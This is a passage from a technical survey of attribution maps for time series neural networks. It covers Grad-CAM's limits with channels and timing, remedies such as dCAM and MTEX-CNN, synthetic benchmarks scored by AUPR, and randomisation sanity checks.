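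$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{k,t}} \qquad\qquad L_t^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{k,t}\Big)$$

If global average pooling feeds a linear output, the gradient is $w_k^c/N$ at every position, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/N$. Grad-CAM's map is then the CAM map divided by N, except that the final ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The factor of N disappears when software rescales the map for display.

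For example, a layer with two filters and four positions might have activations [0, 2, 1, 0] for the first filter and [1, 0, 0, 3] for the second, with output weights of 1 and −0.5. The average activations are 0.75 and 1, so the class score without the constant is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM before the ReLU | −0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.25 |
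| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The Grad-CAM weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and −0.5/4 = −0.125. Before the ReLU, the scores add up to the class score of 0.25. The ReLU sets the two negative scores, −0.125 and −0.375, to zero, so the final map adds up to 0.75, three times the class score.

The lost values are the evidence against the class. Position 4 has a stronger effect than position 3, but in the final map it has the same score as a position with no effect. If the activation at position 4 rose from 3 to 5, the class score would fall from 0.25 to 0, but the map would not change.

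Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative locations in a photograph probably belong to other objects. Without it, their error rate at locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason for using it to locate objects in pictures, but a weaker one for sensor data, where people want to know why the network chose "standing" over "walking", and part of the answer may be a moment that counted against walking. Negating the gradients recovers what the ReLU removed, giving [0.125, 0, 0, 0.375] in the example, though plotting the signed scores would be simpler. Selvaraju and colleagues propose these negated maps for showing which regions would make the network change its decision.

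Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, and it is useful for locating an object in an image. But someone who saw only the map could not tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

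### When the order of events matters

In networks without global average pooling, the gradient can differ between positions, and Grad-CAM loses these differences by averaging. Suppose a network distinguishes sitting down from standing up by whether a jolt comes early or late in the window. One filter detects jolts, and a final layer multiplies its four activations by 1, 0, 0 and −1 and adds the results. A jolt at the start gives activations of [2, 0, 0, 0] and a score of 2. The average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, so the filter's weight is zero and the map is blank, even though the score depends entirely on that jolt.

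This is an extreme case, but partial cancellation can occur whenever fully connected or recurrent layers follow the convolutions, as they do in many activity classifiers. In these networks, the pre-ReLU scores no longer have to sum to any particular quantity.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing each method's maps with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They conclude that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives, which all had lower correlations, but 0.254 is still weak agreement.

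### Why the channels disappear

The first layer of an ordinary one-dimensional network already sums over the channels. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for both the x-axis and the y-axis. A reading of 3 on x and 0 on y gives the same sum as 0 on x and 3 on y. Everything later in the network is therefore identical, including the CAM map, which has one score per position and none per channel. No calculation that uses only the last layer can recover which axis moved.

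*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two badminton strokes, a smash and a clear, recorded in six channels. CAM highlighted the same stretch of time in all six channels, so a coach could learn when the strokes differed but not which part of the movement made the difference. Copying the same scores into every column makes the map look like a full table but adds no information.

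Filtering each channel separately in the first layer does not let CAM score individual channels if the network mixes them straight afterwards. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) built a small network whose first layer applies one filter to each channel and then forms weighted sums across the channels. They used CAM to study how the network assessed rehabilitation exercises from the positions of patients' joints. The standard formula here gives a score for each time step but none for each joint.

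Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation would give each channel its own score at each time step, but we couldn't rely on those scores to show which sensor favoured "upstairs" over "downstairs". Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that passes back only positive values through active units. It is computed at the input, where the channels are still separate, and Selvaraju and colleagues combine it with Grad-CAM in this way for photographs. Grad-CAM gives all channels the same score at a given time step, so the ranking of the channels at that step would come entirely from guided backpropagation, which Selvaraju and colleagues found gives nearly identical maps for different classes.

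### Blur in time

The timing in a map is less precise than it looks because pooling layers shorten the signal, upsampling stretches the map back to the signal's original length, and each position in the last layer depends on a long stretch of readings, called its receptive field.

Suppose a network for the 128-reading phone windows has three convolutional layers with filters of length 5, each followed by pooling that halves the length. The last pooling layer outputs 16 positions, spaced 8 readings apart. Each position depends on 36 readings, or 0.72 seconds at 50 readings a second. Upsampling interpolates between the 16 scores to produce a smooth curve of 128 points, but the interpolated points add no evidence.

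If the person takes two steps a second, the footfalls are 25 readings apart, so every receptive field away from the edges contains at least one footfall. The map could therefore be almost flat even if the network used only footfalls.

Removing the pooling solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues' network has as many positions as readings, but each position still depends on 14 readings. In their deeper network, which has nine convolutional layers in its main path, each position depends on 40. A peak in the map can also be displaced. If a filter spanning 14 readings responds mainly to the first of them, the peak appears six or seven readings after the event.

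Results on photographs suggest that the map's resolution matters. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from one network to enlarge its map from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, and the error in locating objects fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, although classification got worse. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that a 14 × 14 map was too coarse to capture the thin frames of bicycles. The equivalent in a sensor recording would be a spike lasting a few readings.

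An earlier layer gives a sharper map, but the weights $\alpha_k^c$ then summarise more of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps for photographs became less accurate at earlier layers. The best layer may be different for sensor data, as it was in the engine study below.

### Networks that keep the channels apart

The most direct remedy is a two-dimensional convolution whose filters cover several time steps but only one channel. The activations $A_{k,t,d}$ then have a channel index, and so does the map. Boniol and colleagues compare their own method with a network built entirely from such filters. No filter in this network compares two channels, so the network cannot recognise a pattern such as the wrist turning while the elbow stays still. On 23 public datasets, average accuracy was 75.8% for an ordinary convolutional network and 70.1% for the version with separate channels.

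In *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Assaf and Schumann use the two kinds of filter in sequence. Their network, MTEX-CNN, first applies filters to each channel separately and merges the results into a table of time steps and channels, then applies filters that span all the channels. They compute Grad-CAM once for each stage, which gives one map over both time steps and channels and another over time steps only.

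They tested it on solar power plants, predicting average output over four days from seven weather variables and two sensors at the plant. The network was 86% accurate, compared with 87% for an ordinary one-dimensional network. In one example with low output, the map highlighted a time when little sunlight reached the panels. That is plausible, but they showed only two examples and did not check whether the network relied on the highlighted readings. The longer paper, *MTEX-CNN*, adds a second application, predicting rare server outages.

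Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *XCM*, object that MTEX-CNN loses some information about timing because its later filters receive processed features instead of the original signal. They also point out that its feature maps are smaller than the window and need upsampling. Their network, XCM, runs the two kinds of filter side by side on the original window, pads the edges so that the maps keep the window's full size, and ends in global average pooling. They report that XCM located the relevant readings in a synthetic dataset more precisely than MTEX-CNN did. Padding removes the need for upsampling, but each score still depends on all the readings the filter covers.

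*TSEM* (2022) takes this further by using a recurrent network to weight the time steps of the convolutional feature maps, and reports better results than XCM.

Even with separate channels, the channel scores can be wrong. For a map with channels, Grad-CAM computes

$$L_{t,d}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{k,t,d}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is an average over all time steps and channels, so it is the same for every channel. Suppose a filter detects equally tall peaks on the x-axis and the y-axis. If the later layers use the peak on x and ignore the one on y, Grad-CAM still gives both the same score. The map shows where the filter found its pattern, but only partly shows which of those places affected the output. This problem can arise in MTEX-CNN and XCM because their later filters have separate weights for each channel.

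### Extra terms for time and series

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, changed the weight itself. Their network predicts how long a simulated aircraft engine will run before it fails, from windows of 160 time steps and 20 series such as temperatures, pressures and fan speeds. With $g_{k,t,d}$ for the gradient of the prediction with respect to one activation, their weight is

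$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{TD}\sum_{t,d} g_{k,t,d} + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_{k,t,d} + \sigma\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_d g_{k,t,d}$$

Setting β and σ to zero gives ordinary Grad-CAM. Solís-Martín and colleagues call the β term the contribution of time and the σ term the contribution of the individual series. But as the formula is written, the β term averages over time and leaves a separate value for each series, so it is the term that can distinguish between channels. The σ term leaves a separate value for each time step.

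They tried values from 0 to 1 for both β and σ and got the best results with β = 0.9 and σ = 0. According to their labels, this means the term for individual series was useless. If their code follows the formula, it instead means that letting the weights differ between channels helped, which would fit the example of the two peaks.

Their evidence that the maps improved is limited. They compared Grad-CAM with four other methods on eight measures, and it scored highest on five. It tied with several other methods on two of those five, one of which only checks that identical inputs get identical maps. They also seem to have chosen β, σ and the layer using the same measures and the same 256 windows as in the comparison, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage. The best layer was the second, well before the last. Earlier layers did better on some measures, including stability, and later layers did better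 on others.

### dCAM: changing the order of the channels

Boniol and colleagues wanted a network that could compare channels and still produce a score for each one. Their method, dCAM, gives the network the same channels in different orders and observes how the activations change. For three channels x, y and z, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the window as a stack of three rows with the channels in the orders (x, y, z), (y, z, x) and (z, x, y). Each channel occupies each place exactly once.
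2. Train a convolutional network with global average pooling on these stacks. Every filter covers a whole row, so it can compare channels.
3. Compute CAM, which now gives one curve over time for each row. A high value means that this order of channels produced a strong response, but does not show which channel caused it.
4. For each channel and place, look up the row where the channel has that place and record the row's CAM value.
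5. Repeat the lookup for many random starting orders, 100 in their tests, and average the results. The network needs no further training.
6. At each time step, calculate how much a channel's average varies between places, and multiply this variance by the overall mean of the map at that time step.

The variance indicates which channels matter because the filter weights are tied to positions, not channels. If a channel contains the decisive pattern, the score depends on whether the weight at that channel's position responds to the pattern. Moving an irrelevant channel should make little difference. The mean identifies the relevant time steps, but it cannot separate the channels, because each channel occupies every position once and they all have the same mean.

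Suppose that, at some moment, only channel x matters, and the CAM value is 5, 1 or 0 when x is in the first, second or third place. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.67. Channel y is irrelevant, but its place restricts where x can be. When y is first, x must be second or third, which gives an average of 0.5. The averages for the other two places are 2.5 and 3, so y has a variance of 1.17. Multiplying by the mean gives scores of 9.3 for x and 2.3 for y. (The published formula uses a multiple of the mean, which changes only the scale.)

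So an irrelevant channel still gets a quarter of the score here. In general, when only one of D channels matters, each of the others gets 1/(D − 1)² of its score. With ten channels this is about 1%, which is negligible. With two channels it is 100%, because moving one channel always moves the other. dCAM therefore cannot distinguish between two channels at all, although Boniol and colleagues do not discuss this case.

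The method was tested on series that were ordinary except for foreign patterns inserted into two randomly chosen channels. In one task, the network had to detect whether the patterns were present. In a harder task, both classes contained the patterns, and the network had to detect whether they occurred at the same time. The table shows how well the maps located the patterns in series built from recordings of starlight, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

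| Task | Channels | CAM | CAM with separate channels | MTEX-CNN | dCAM | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the patterns present? | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Are the patterns present? | 100 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Do they coincide? | 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Do they coincide? | 20 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Do they coincide? | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

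Every column for a real method except MTEX-CNN uses a version of the same residual network. Ordinary CAM was bound to do badly because Boniol and colleagues had to copy its scores to every channel. Keeping the channels separate worked far better than dCAM when each channel could be judged by itself, but it failed when the network had to compare channels. In that second case, though, the network's accuracy on ten channels was only 53%, barely above chance, so it had not learned the difference and no map of it could have shown where the difference was.

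The same explanation applies to dCAM's failure with 100 channels, where its network was 56% accurate. To spot such cases, Boniol and colleagues suggest checking what share of the reordered inputs the network still classifies correctly. When that share was low, the map was usually poor, though a map could also be poor when the share was high.

The rearrangement did not generally reduce accuracy on the 23 public datasets. The residual network averaged 79.3% accuracy with it and 76.6% without it, but a third type of network became slightly less accurate.

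The main drawback is the amount of computation. Boniol and colleagues estimate that the work for each pass grows with the square of the number of channels rather than in proportion to it. Running 100 orders of 6 channels takes roughly 600 times as much work as one ordinary pass on the same channels, and running 100 orders of 76 channels takes roughly 7,600 times as much. The passes can run in parallel, but more channels also require more orders before the map stabilizes.

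dCAM has been applied to recordings from 76 sensors of surgeons stitching with a robot. The network learned to recognise novices with 100% accuracy, but there were only 39 recordings, and a fifth of them were held back from training. For novices, dCAM highlighted the angles of the grippers on the surgeon's controls and the rotation of the instrument tips, while speeds scored low. It also highlighted the moment when the left hand pulls the suture, as ordinary CAM had in an earlier study. Identifying the sensors as well as the moment is more useful to a trainee than giving a time interval alone, but nobody knows the correct map for these recordings.

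All of these remedies except the extra terms in the weight require a network with a particular structure, whereas Grad-CAM's original advantage was that it could explain an existing network without changing it. An engineer who already uses a one-dimensional network would have to train a replacement, and the new map would explain the replacement, which may rely on different sensors than the original.

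### Grad-CAM on transformers

The later layers of a transformer have a list of numbers, called a token, for each position instead of convolutional filter activations. We can treat $H_{n,k}$, the k-th number in token n, as the activation of filter k at position n and use the same formulas to get one score per token. If each token is a patch that mixes all the channels, the map again has no separate scores for each channel, and its time resolution is the length of a patch.

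In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) used this approach on ECGs. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on more than a million recordings to recognise 77 heart conditions. For the convolutional network, they applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. For the transformer, they arranged the tokens from the last attention block as a time series and applied Grad-CAM to that series.

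The timing of a Grad-CAM map is harder to interpret for a transformer than for a convolutional network. A convolutional activation can depend only on readings within its receptive field, whereas attention can move information from any token to any other. For example, information about a heartbeat in second 2 of a recording could end up in a token from second 7. Grad-CAM would then highlight second 7 instead of the heartbeat. Transformers also pass each token's own content forward through shortcut connections, so the map may still line up roughly with the signal, but the Grad-CAM formula does not guarantee this.

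The numbers in a token can also be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU. A negative number with a negative weight adds to the score, so a high score no longer means that a pattern was present. If the classifier uses only a separate summary token, the other tokens in the final output have a gradient of zero, so the map is blank for all of them and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer.

In the examples that Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues reviewed, Grad-CAM highlighted features that cardiologists would look for, such as irregular beats in atrial fibrillation and a raised ST segment (the stretch after the main spike) in a heart attack. The transformer's maps were generally more focused than the convolutional network's. The researchers describe these results as qualitative insight and not a full assessment.

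## Synthetic series with known answers

Researchers can test attribution maps against a known answer by generating synthetic recordings. They fill a window with random noise, add a signal to chosen cells, and let that signal alone determine the label. After training a network to predict the label, they compute attribution maps and check whether the high scores fall on the cells that contain the signal.

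### Precision, recall and AUPR

Precision is the share of marked cells that contain the signal. Recall is the share of signal cells that the map marks. If TP is the number of marked signal cells, FP the number of marked cells without signal and FN the number of signal cells left unmarked, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

For example, a window with 5 time steps and 4 channels has 20 cells. Suppose the signal occupies two channels during two time steps, or four cells. A map that marks all four channels during those two time steps marks eight cells, so its recall is 4/4 = 1 but its precision is only 4/8 = 0.5. A map that marks only two cells, both in the signal, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

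Attribution maps give each cell a score, so precision and recall depend on the threshold above which a cell counts as marked. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which Boniol and colleagues also used to test dCAM, covers all thresholds. One way to calculate it is to rank the cells by score and average the precision at each signal cell. If the four signal cells rank 1st, 3rd, 4th and 8th, the precisions are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/2, and the AUPR is about 0.73. A random ranking has an AUPR close to the share of cells that contain the signal, here 0.2, so AUPRs from datasets with different shares aren't directly comparable.

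### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built a test of this kind in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, and several later studies reuse it. Each window has 50 time steps and 50 channels. The background comes from one of seven random processes: Gaussian noise, two kinds of noisy oscillation, three processes in which each reading depends on earlier ones, and a mixture of Gaussian processes. In most datasets, every signal cell is 1 higher than the background for one class and 1 lower for the other.

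The signal cells form a block, and its shape varies. In a follow-up paper, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, give the sizes:

| Layout | Time steps × channels with signal | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | 30 × 30 | 36% |
| Small middle box | 15 × 15 | 9% |
| Rare time | 6 × 40 | 9.6% |
| Rare feature | 40 × 6 | 9.6% |
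| Positional | 20 × 20 | 16% |

The first four layouts also have a version in which the block moves from window to window. In the positional layout, the label depends on the signal's position rather than its value, with one version for position in time and one for position among the channels. That makes ten layouts, and combining each with seven processes gives 70 datasets.

Ismail and colleagues trained four types of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over the inputs at different time steps, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which is a one-dimensional convolutional network for long sequences. They compared ten attribution methods, including IG but not CAM or Grad-CAM, with a random map. The main results cover only models with more than 95% accuracy.

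Their precision and recall weight each cell by its score. If a map marks one signal cell with a score of 9 and one noise cell with a score of 1, the weighted precision is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The maps often had high scores at the right time steps, but nearly every channel scored high there, whether or not it contained signal. Recall by channel was very high and precision very low, as with the map that marked eight cells in the example above. For the middle box and the rare feature layout, many combinations of network and method didn't find the signal at all.

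The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For the ordinary LSTM, replacing the highest-scored cells reduced accuracy about as much as replacing random cells.

### The same window as a series and as an image

Ismail and colleagues also gave the windows to an ordinary image network as images, with time on one axis and channels on the other. Its gradients were largest at the correct time steps in the correct channels, while the TCN's gradients were large across all channels at a given time step.

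Ismail and colleagues then converted 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into series with different numbers of channels. When a TCN received all 784 pixels as a single channel, its maps were clear. The maps were harder to interpret with two channels of 392 pixels each, and poor with 28 channels. The researchers conclude that attribution maps fail when time and channels are combined, but do not establish the mathematical reason.

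Part of the reason may be that the filters in the TCN's first layer cover every channel and keep the same weights at every time step. When the gradients at the filters' outputs are large, every channel with a sizeable weight gets a large gradient at that moment. If the network already classifies every window correctly, further training does little to shrink the weights of noisy channels to zero. An image filter covers only a few neighbouring channels, so the gradients for noise far from the box are separate from those inside it.

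The comparison also favours the image network because the signal channels are next to each other, whereas the order of channels in real sensor data is largely arbitrary. Ismail and colleagues warn against concluding that people should treat time series as images, because doing so often makes the model less accurate.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding time steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

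1. Compute the ordinary attribution map.
2. Set all channels to zero at one time step, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is the relevance of that time step. Repeat this for every time step.
3. For each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel to zero, compute the map again and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the relevance of that channel. Repeat this for every channel.
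4. Multiply the relevance of the time step by the relevance of the channel to get the score of the cell.

The published algorithm is inconsistent about step 3. The written description sets the channel to zero only at the time step in question, but the formula sets it to zero throughout the window. If the formula is right, a channel has the same relevance at every time step. If the x-axis mattered only at the start of a window and the y-axis only at the end, the map would then give both axes high scores at both times.

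On the TCN, rescaling the plain gradient raised its AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 for the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box. The best method without rescaling, a combination of DeepLIFT and SHAP, scored 0.344 and 0.288. These figures don't include IG, but example maps made with IG also looked better after rescaling. Two methods that add random noise to the input, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, did not benefit from rescaling.

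The gain for the middle box is small. Signal cells fill 36% of that window, so a random ranking would have an unweighted AUPR of about 0.36. The weighted scores aren't strictly comparable with this figure, but a map that scores 0.399 is still far from reliable.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Without a threshold, a window of T time steps and D channels needs about T + TD extra maps. For the phone windows with 128 time steps and 6 channels, that is 896 maps. If each is an IG map with 200 points, the total is about 179,000 backward passes instead of 200. Skipping the least relevant 90% of time steps reduces the number of maps to about 205. A faster variant sets each time step and each channel to zero only once, which takes T + D = 134 maps, but it always has the problem with the x-axis and y-axis described above.

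Rescaled scores are products of absolute changes, so they have no sign and lose the completeness of IG.

Researchers have nevertheless adopted the idea. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with IG to analyse lung scans taken over the breathing cycle. *WinTSR* (2024) is a windowed version that also handles forecasting.

### Training the network to give clearer maps

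In their 2021 paper, Ismail and colleagues changed the network instead of the attribution method. In saliency-guided training, each training step computes the gradients for a window X and replaces the readings with the smallest gradients by random values, which gives an altered window X̃. The network f then learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

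The first term is the usual classification error for the label y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the readings that the network barely uses become random, and so penalises the network for reacting to them. λ sets the weight of the second term, and a value of 1 worked in all the paper's experiments.

The table shows how far the weighted precision and recall of IG were above those of a random map, averaged over the ten layouts.

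| Network | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, guided training | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| TCN | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.176 |

IG improved on three of the four networks and got slightly worse on the transformer. With ordinary training, IG's precision on the TCN was 0.233 above random, compared with 0.106 for the plain gradient, so the choice of method mattered more here than the 2020 results suggest.

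Guided training changed only the network, not the attribution method or the data. Some of the noise in the original maps was therefore probably faithful, because the original networks reacted to irrelevant readings.

Guided training needs twice the memory and takes longer, about 155 minutes instead of 47 on a standard image dataset. The share of readings to replace also has to suit the dataset, and Ismail and colleagues used shares from 2% to 90%. They knew how many cells were irrelevant in their synthetic data, but an engineer with real recordings has to guess.

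### When a faithful map scores badly

These tests assume that a good map marks all the signal cells and nothing else. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge in both the design and the discussion of their benchmark that a model may not need every signal cell. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises the more general objection that the model may not have learned what the designer put into the data, so a bad score could be the fault of either the model or the map.

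A calculation for the middle box with Gaussian noise shows how far the model and the designer can diverge. Each of the 900 signal cells has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of any three of them has a mean of ±3 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so its sign gives the right class 96% of the time. A network could pass the 95% threshold with three cells out of 900, and a faithful map of that network would have a recall of 0.3%. (The weighted recall in the benchmark is more forgiving, since a signal cell with a score of zero doesn't count as missed.)

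A network can also use cells that contain no signal. The sum of all 2,500 cells has a mean of ±900 and a standard deviation of 50, so its sign is practically always right. A network that computed this sum would respond equally strongly to noise cells and signal cells, so its plain gradient map would be uniform. The map would be perfectly faithful to the network, but its precision would be 36%, no better than chance.

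The signal in these datasets is also simple enough for a linear classifier that ignores the order of the time steps to detect. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated three datasets from the same benchmark, with 20 channels and signal in 5% of the cells, and such a classifier did particularly well on them. Serramazza and colleagues concluded that such data are unsuitable for time series analysis.

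If the signal is the only difference between the classes, high accuracy shows that the network uses some of the signal, but not that it uses all of it or ignores the noise. The usual argument that an accurate network must be using the signal is therefore only partly convincing. It also depends on there being no other differences between the classes, and Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth* that the process of generating the data may accidentally introduce some.

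A better reply is to take the correct answer from the model instead of the data. In a linear model, each reading contributes its weight times its value, and *The Blame Problem* describes studies that use these contributions as the known answer. This doesn't help much in testing IG, because IG with a baseline of zero returns exactly that product for a linear model. Its guaranteed perfect score wouldn't show how accurate its maps of deep networks are. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) instead built a small convolutional network by hand, so they knew what each filter did. That approach is hard to extend to networks with thousands of learned filters.

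Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the answer on the trained model. They remove one part of the input at a time and record how much the output changes:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the part removed and $g_j$ is its importance. The time series come from silhouettes of artificial birds, traced as the distance from the outline to the centre, so removing a wing changes a particular stretch of the series. The framework keeps these altered inputs within the range of the training data, so the model isn't tested on signals unlike its training data. The time series model had an F1 score of only 0.63, but this matters less than usual because the known answer describes what the model does, even when its prediction is wrong.

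This approach still doesn't account for redundancy. If the wing and the tail are each enough to identify the bird, removing either one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested IG only on images and tables, and their time series have a single channel.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes abandoning known answers altogether. Its evaluation method, AXE, needs neither an ideal explanation nor a measurement of how sensitive the model is to each input.

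### Newer test sets

Baer's xaitimesynth is a Python package that makes planted-signal tests easier to build and repeat. Users choose a background, such as noise or a random walk, and a feature to add to it, such as a peak or an oscillation. The package records which cells contain the feature in each channel. It also calculates AUPR and other scores. Baer doesn't report any results for IG.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) test IG on similar data. Their series have one channel and 150 time steps, and the two classes differ in the height or length of a feature at a random position. They rescale AUPR so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for IG ranged from −0.10 to 0.71 across two convolutional networks and eight datasets.

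The lowest scores occurred when the network had to distinguish a raised stretch of 30 time steps from one of 60. Both networks were 100% accurate, yet IG scored −0.10 for the longer stretch. Baer and colleagues suggest that the maps mark the points where the level changes instead of the whole stretch. Using only these two edges would be a sensible way to solve the task, since they determine the length, and a faithful map would then score badly.

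The known answers for this dataset may also be wrong. Baer and colleagues standardise the series before training. If they standardise each series separately, as their description suggests, a longer raised stretch lowers the rest of the series more. I calculate from their parameters that the background would average −0.31 in one class and −0.57 in the other, so the network could learn from cells that supposedly contain no signal.

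*AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds competing patterns to the background. Its windows have 128 time steps and four channels, and each of three classes has its own short patterns, 16 time steps long. Two of the four test sets also contain distractors, which are strong patterns unrelated to the class. The other two contain a weak offset along the whole last channel. The table compares the AUPR of IG with that of a random map and of AnchorMoE. The AnchorMoE network calculates its class scores as a sum of contributions from stretches of the window, so it supplies its own attributions.

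| Test set | Random | IG | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns, one distractor | 0.392 | 0.734 | 0.799 |
| Two patterns, three distractors | 0.396 | 0.657 | 0.746 |
| One pattern, weak offset | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.584 |
| Two patterns, weak offset | 0.389 | 0.458 | 0.643 |

IG performed well with distractors and had the highest AUPR of the eight separate attribution methods on both sets. It was barely better than random when there was an offset. But the offset depends on the class, and Xie and colleagues deliberately left it out of the correct answer. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the average of 128 readings has a standard error of about 0.016, and even an offset of 0.05 would stand out. A network could therefore classify the windows by the offset, and a map that faithfully showed this would score lower.

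*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) has a similar complication in a forecasting test. One of its datasets contains a short pulse that affects future values and a weaker, noisy copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same channel. The correct answer excludes the copy, although a network might reasonably use it to estimate the pulse's size.

These newer results give little evidence about whether IG finds the right channels. Baer and colleagues used only one channel, and the correct answers in the AnchorMoE test sets mark stretches of time without distinguishing channels. The 2021 results for the rare feature layout are more informative because only 6 of the 50 channels contain signal. A map that gave every channel the same score at the right time steps would have a precision of 6/50 = 0.12, which is 0.024 above chance. Ismail and colleagues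 found that, with ordinary training, IG's precision was 0.246 above chance on the TCN, so it must have favoured the right channels there. It was 0.029 above chance on the transformer, about what marking whole time steps would achieve, and 0.039 below chance on the ordinary LSTM. Guided training raised the three figures to 0.451, 0.139 and 0.006 above chance, respectively.

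## Simulated brain signals, randomised models and rhythms

An attribution method can find planted signals without reflecting the network. If the planted signal is a tall peak, a program that marks the highest readings in each window will find it every time, whatever the network does. Researchers detect such methods by randomising the network and checking whether the attribution map changes.

### The randomisation test

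*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions of this test for image classifiers. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, both one layer at a time and cumulatively from the output layer down until no trained weights remain, and recomputes the map for the same input. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network of the same design until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images.

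A method that returns nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one cannot explain what the trained network learned. An edge detector is an extreme case, since it outlines the objects in a photograph without using any classifier. Its output still looks much like the maps of some attribution methods.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that passes back only positive values, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, and so did its product with Grad-CAM.

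When the Integrated Gradients scores kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but it stayed high when absolute values were used. In one example with absolute values, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised.

The factor x − x′ in the formula explains the difference. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that multiplying by the input makes the map reflect the input's structure, whatever the model's parameters. Suppose an ECG reads 0.1 between heartbeats and 1.5 at the tall spike, and the baseline is zero. A random network might have gradients of similar size everywhere, with random signs. The absolute IG scores would then be about 15 times larger at the spike than between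 beats. A cardiologist could find this map convincing even though the network's parameters are random.

Anyone who plots absolute IG scores, or averages them to rank EEG channels as Šarčević and Frid did, should therefore compute the same map for a network with random weights as a comparison.

### Objections to the test

A method can pass and still be useless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise gets close to the best possible result. Many studies compare maps A and B with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. Apart from a small constant, one factor in it is

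$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

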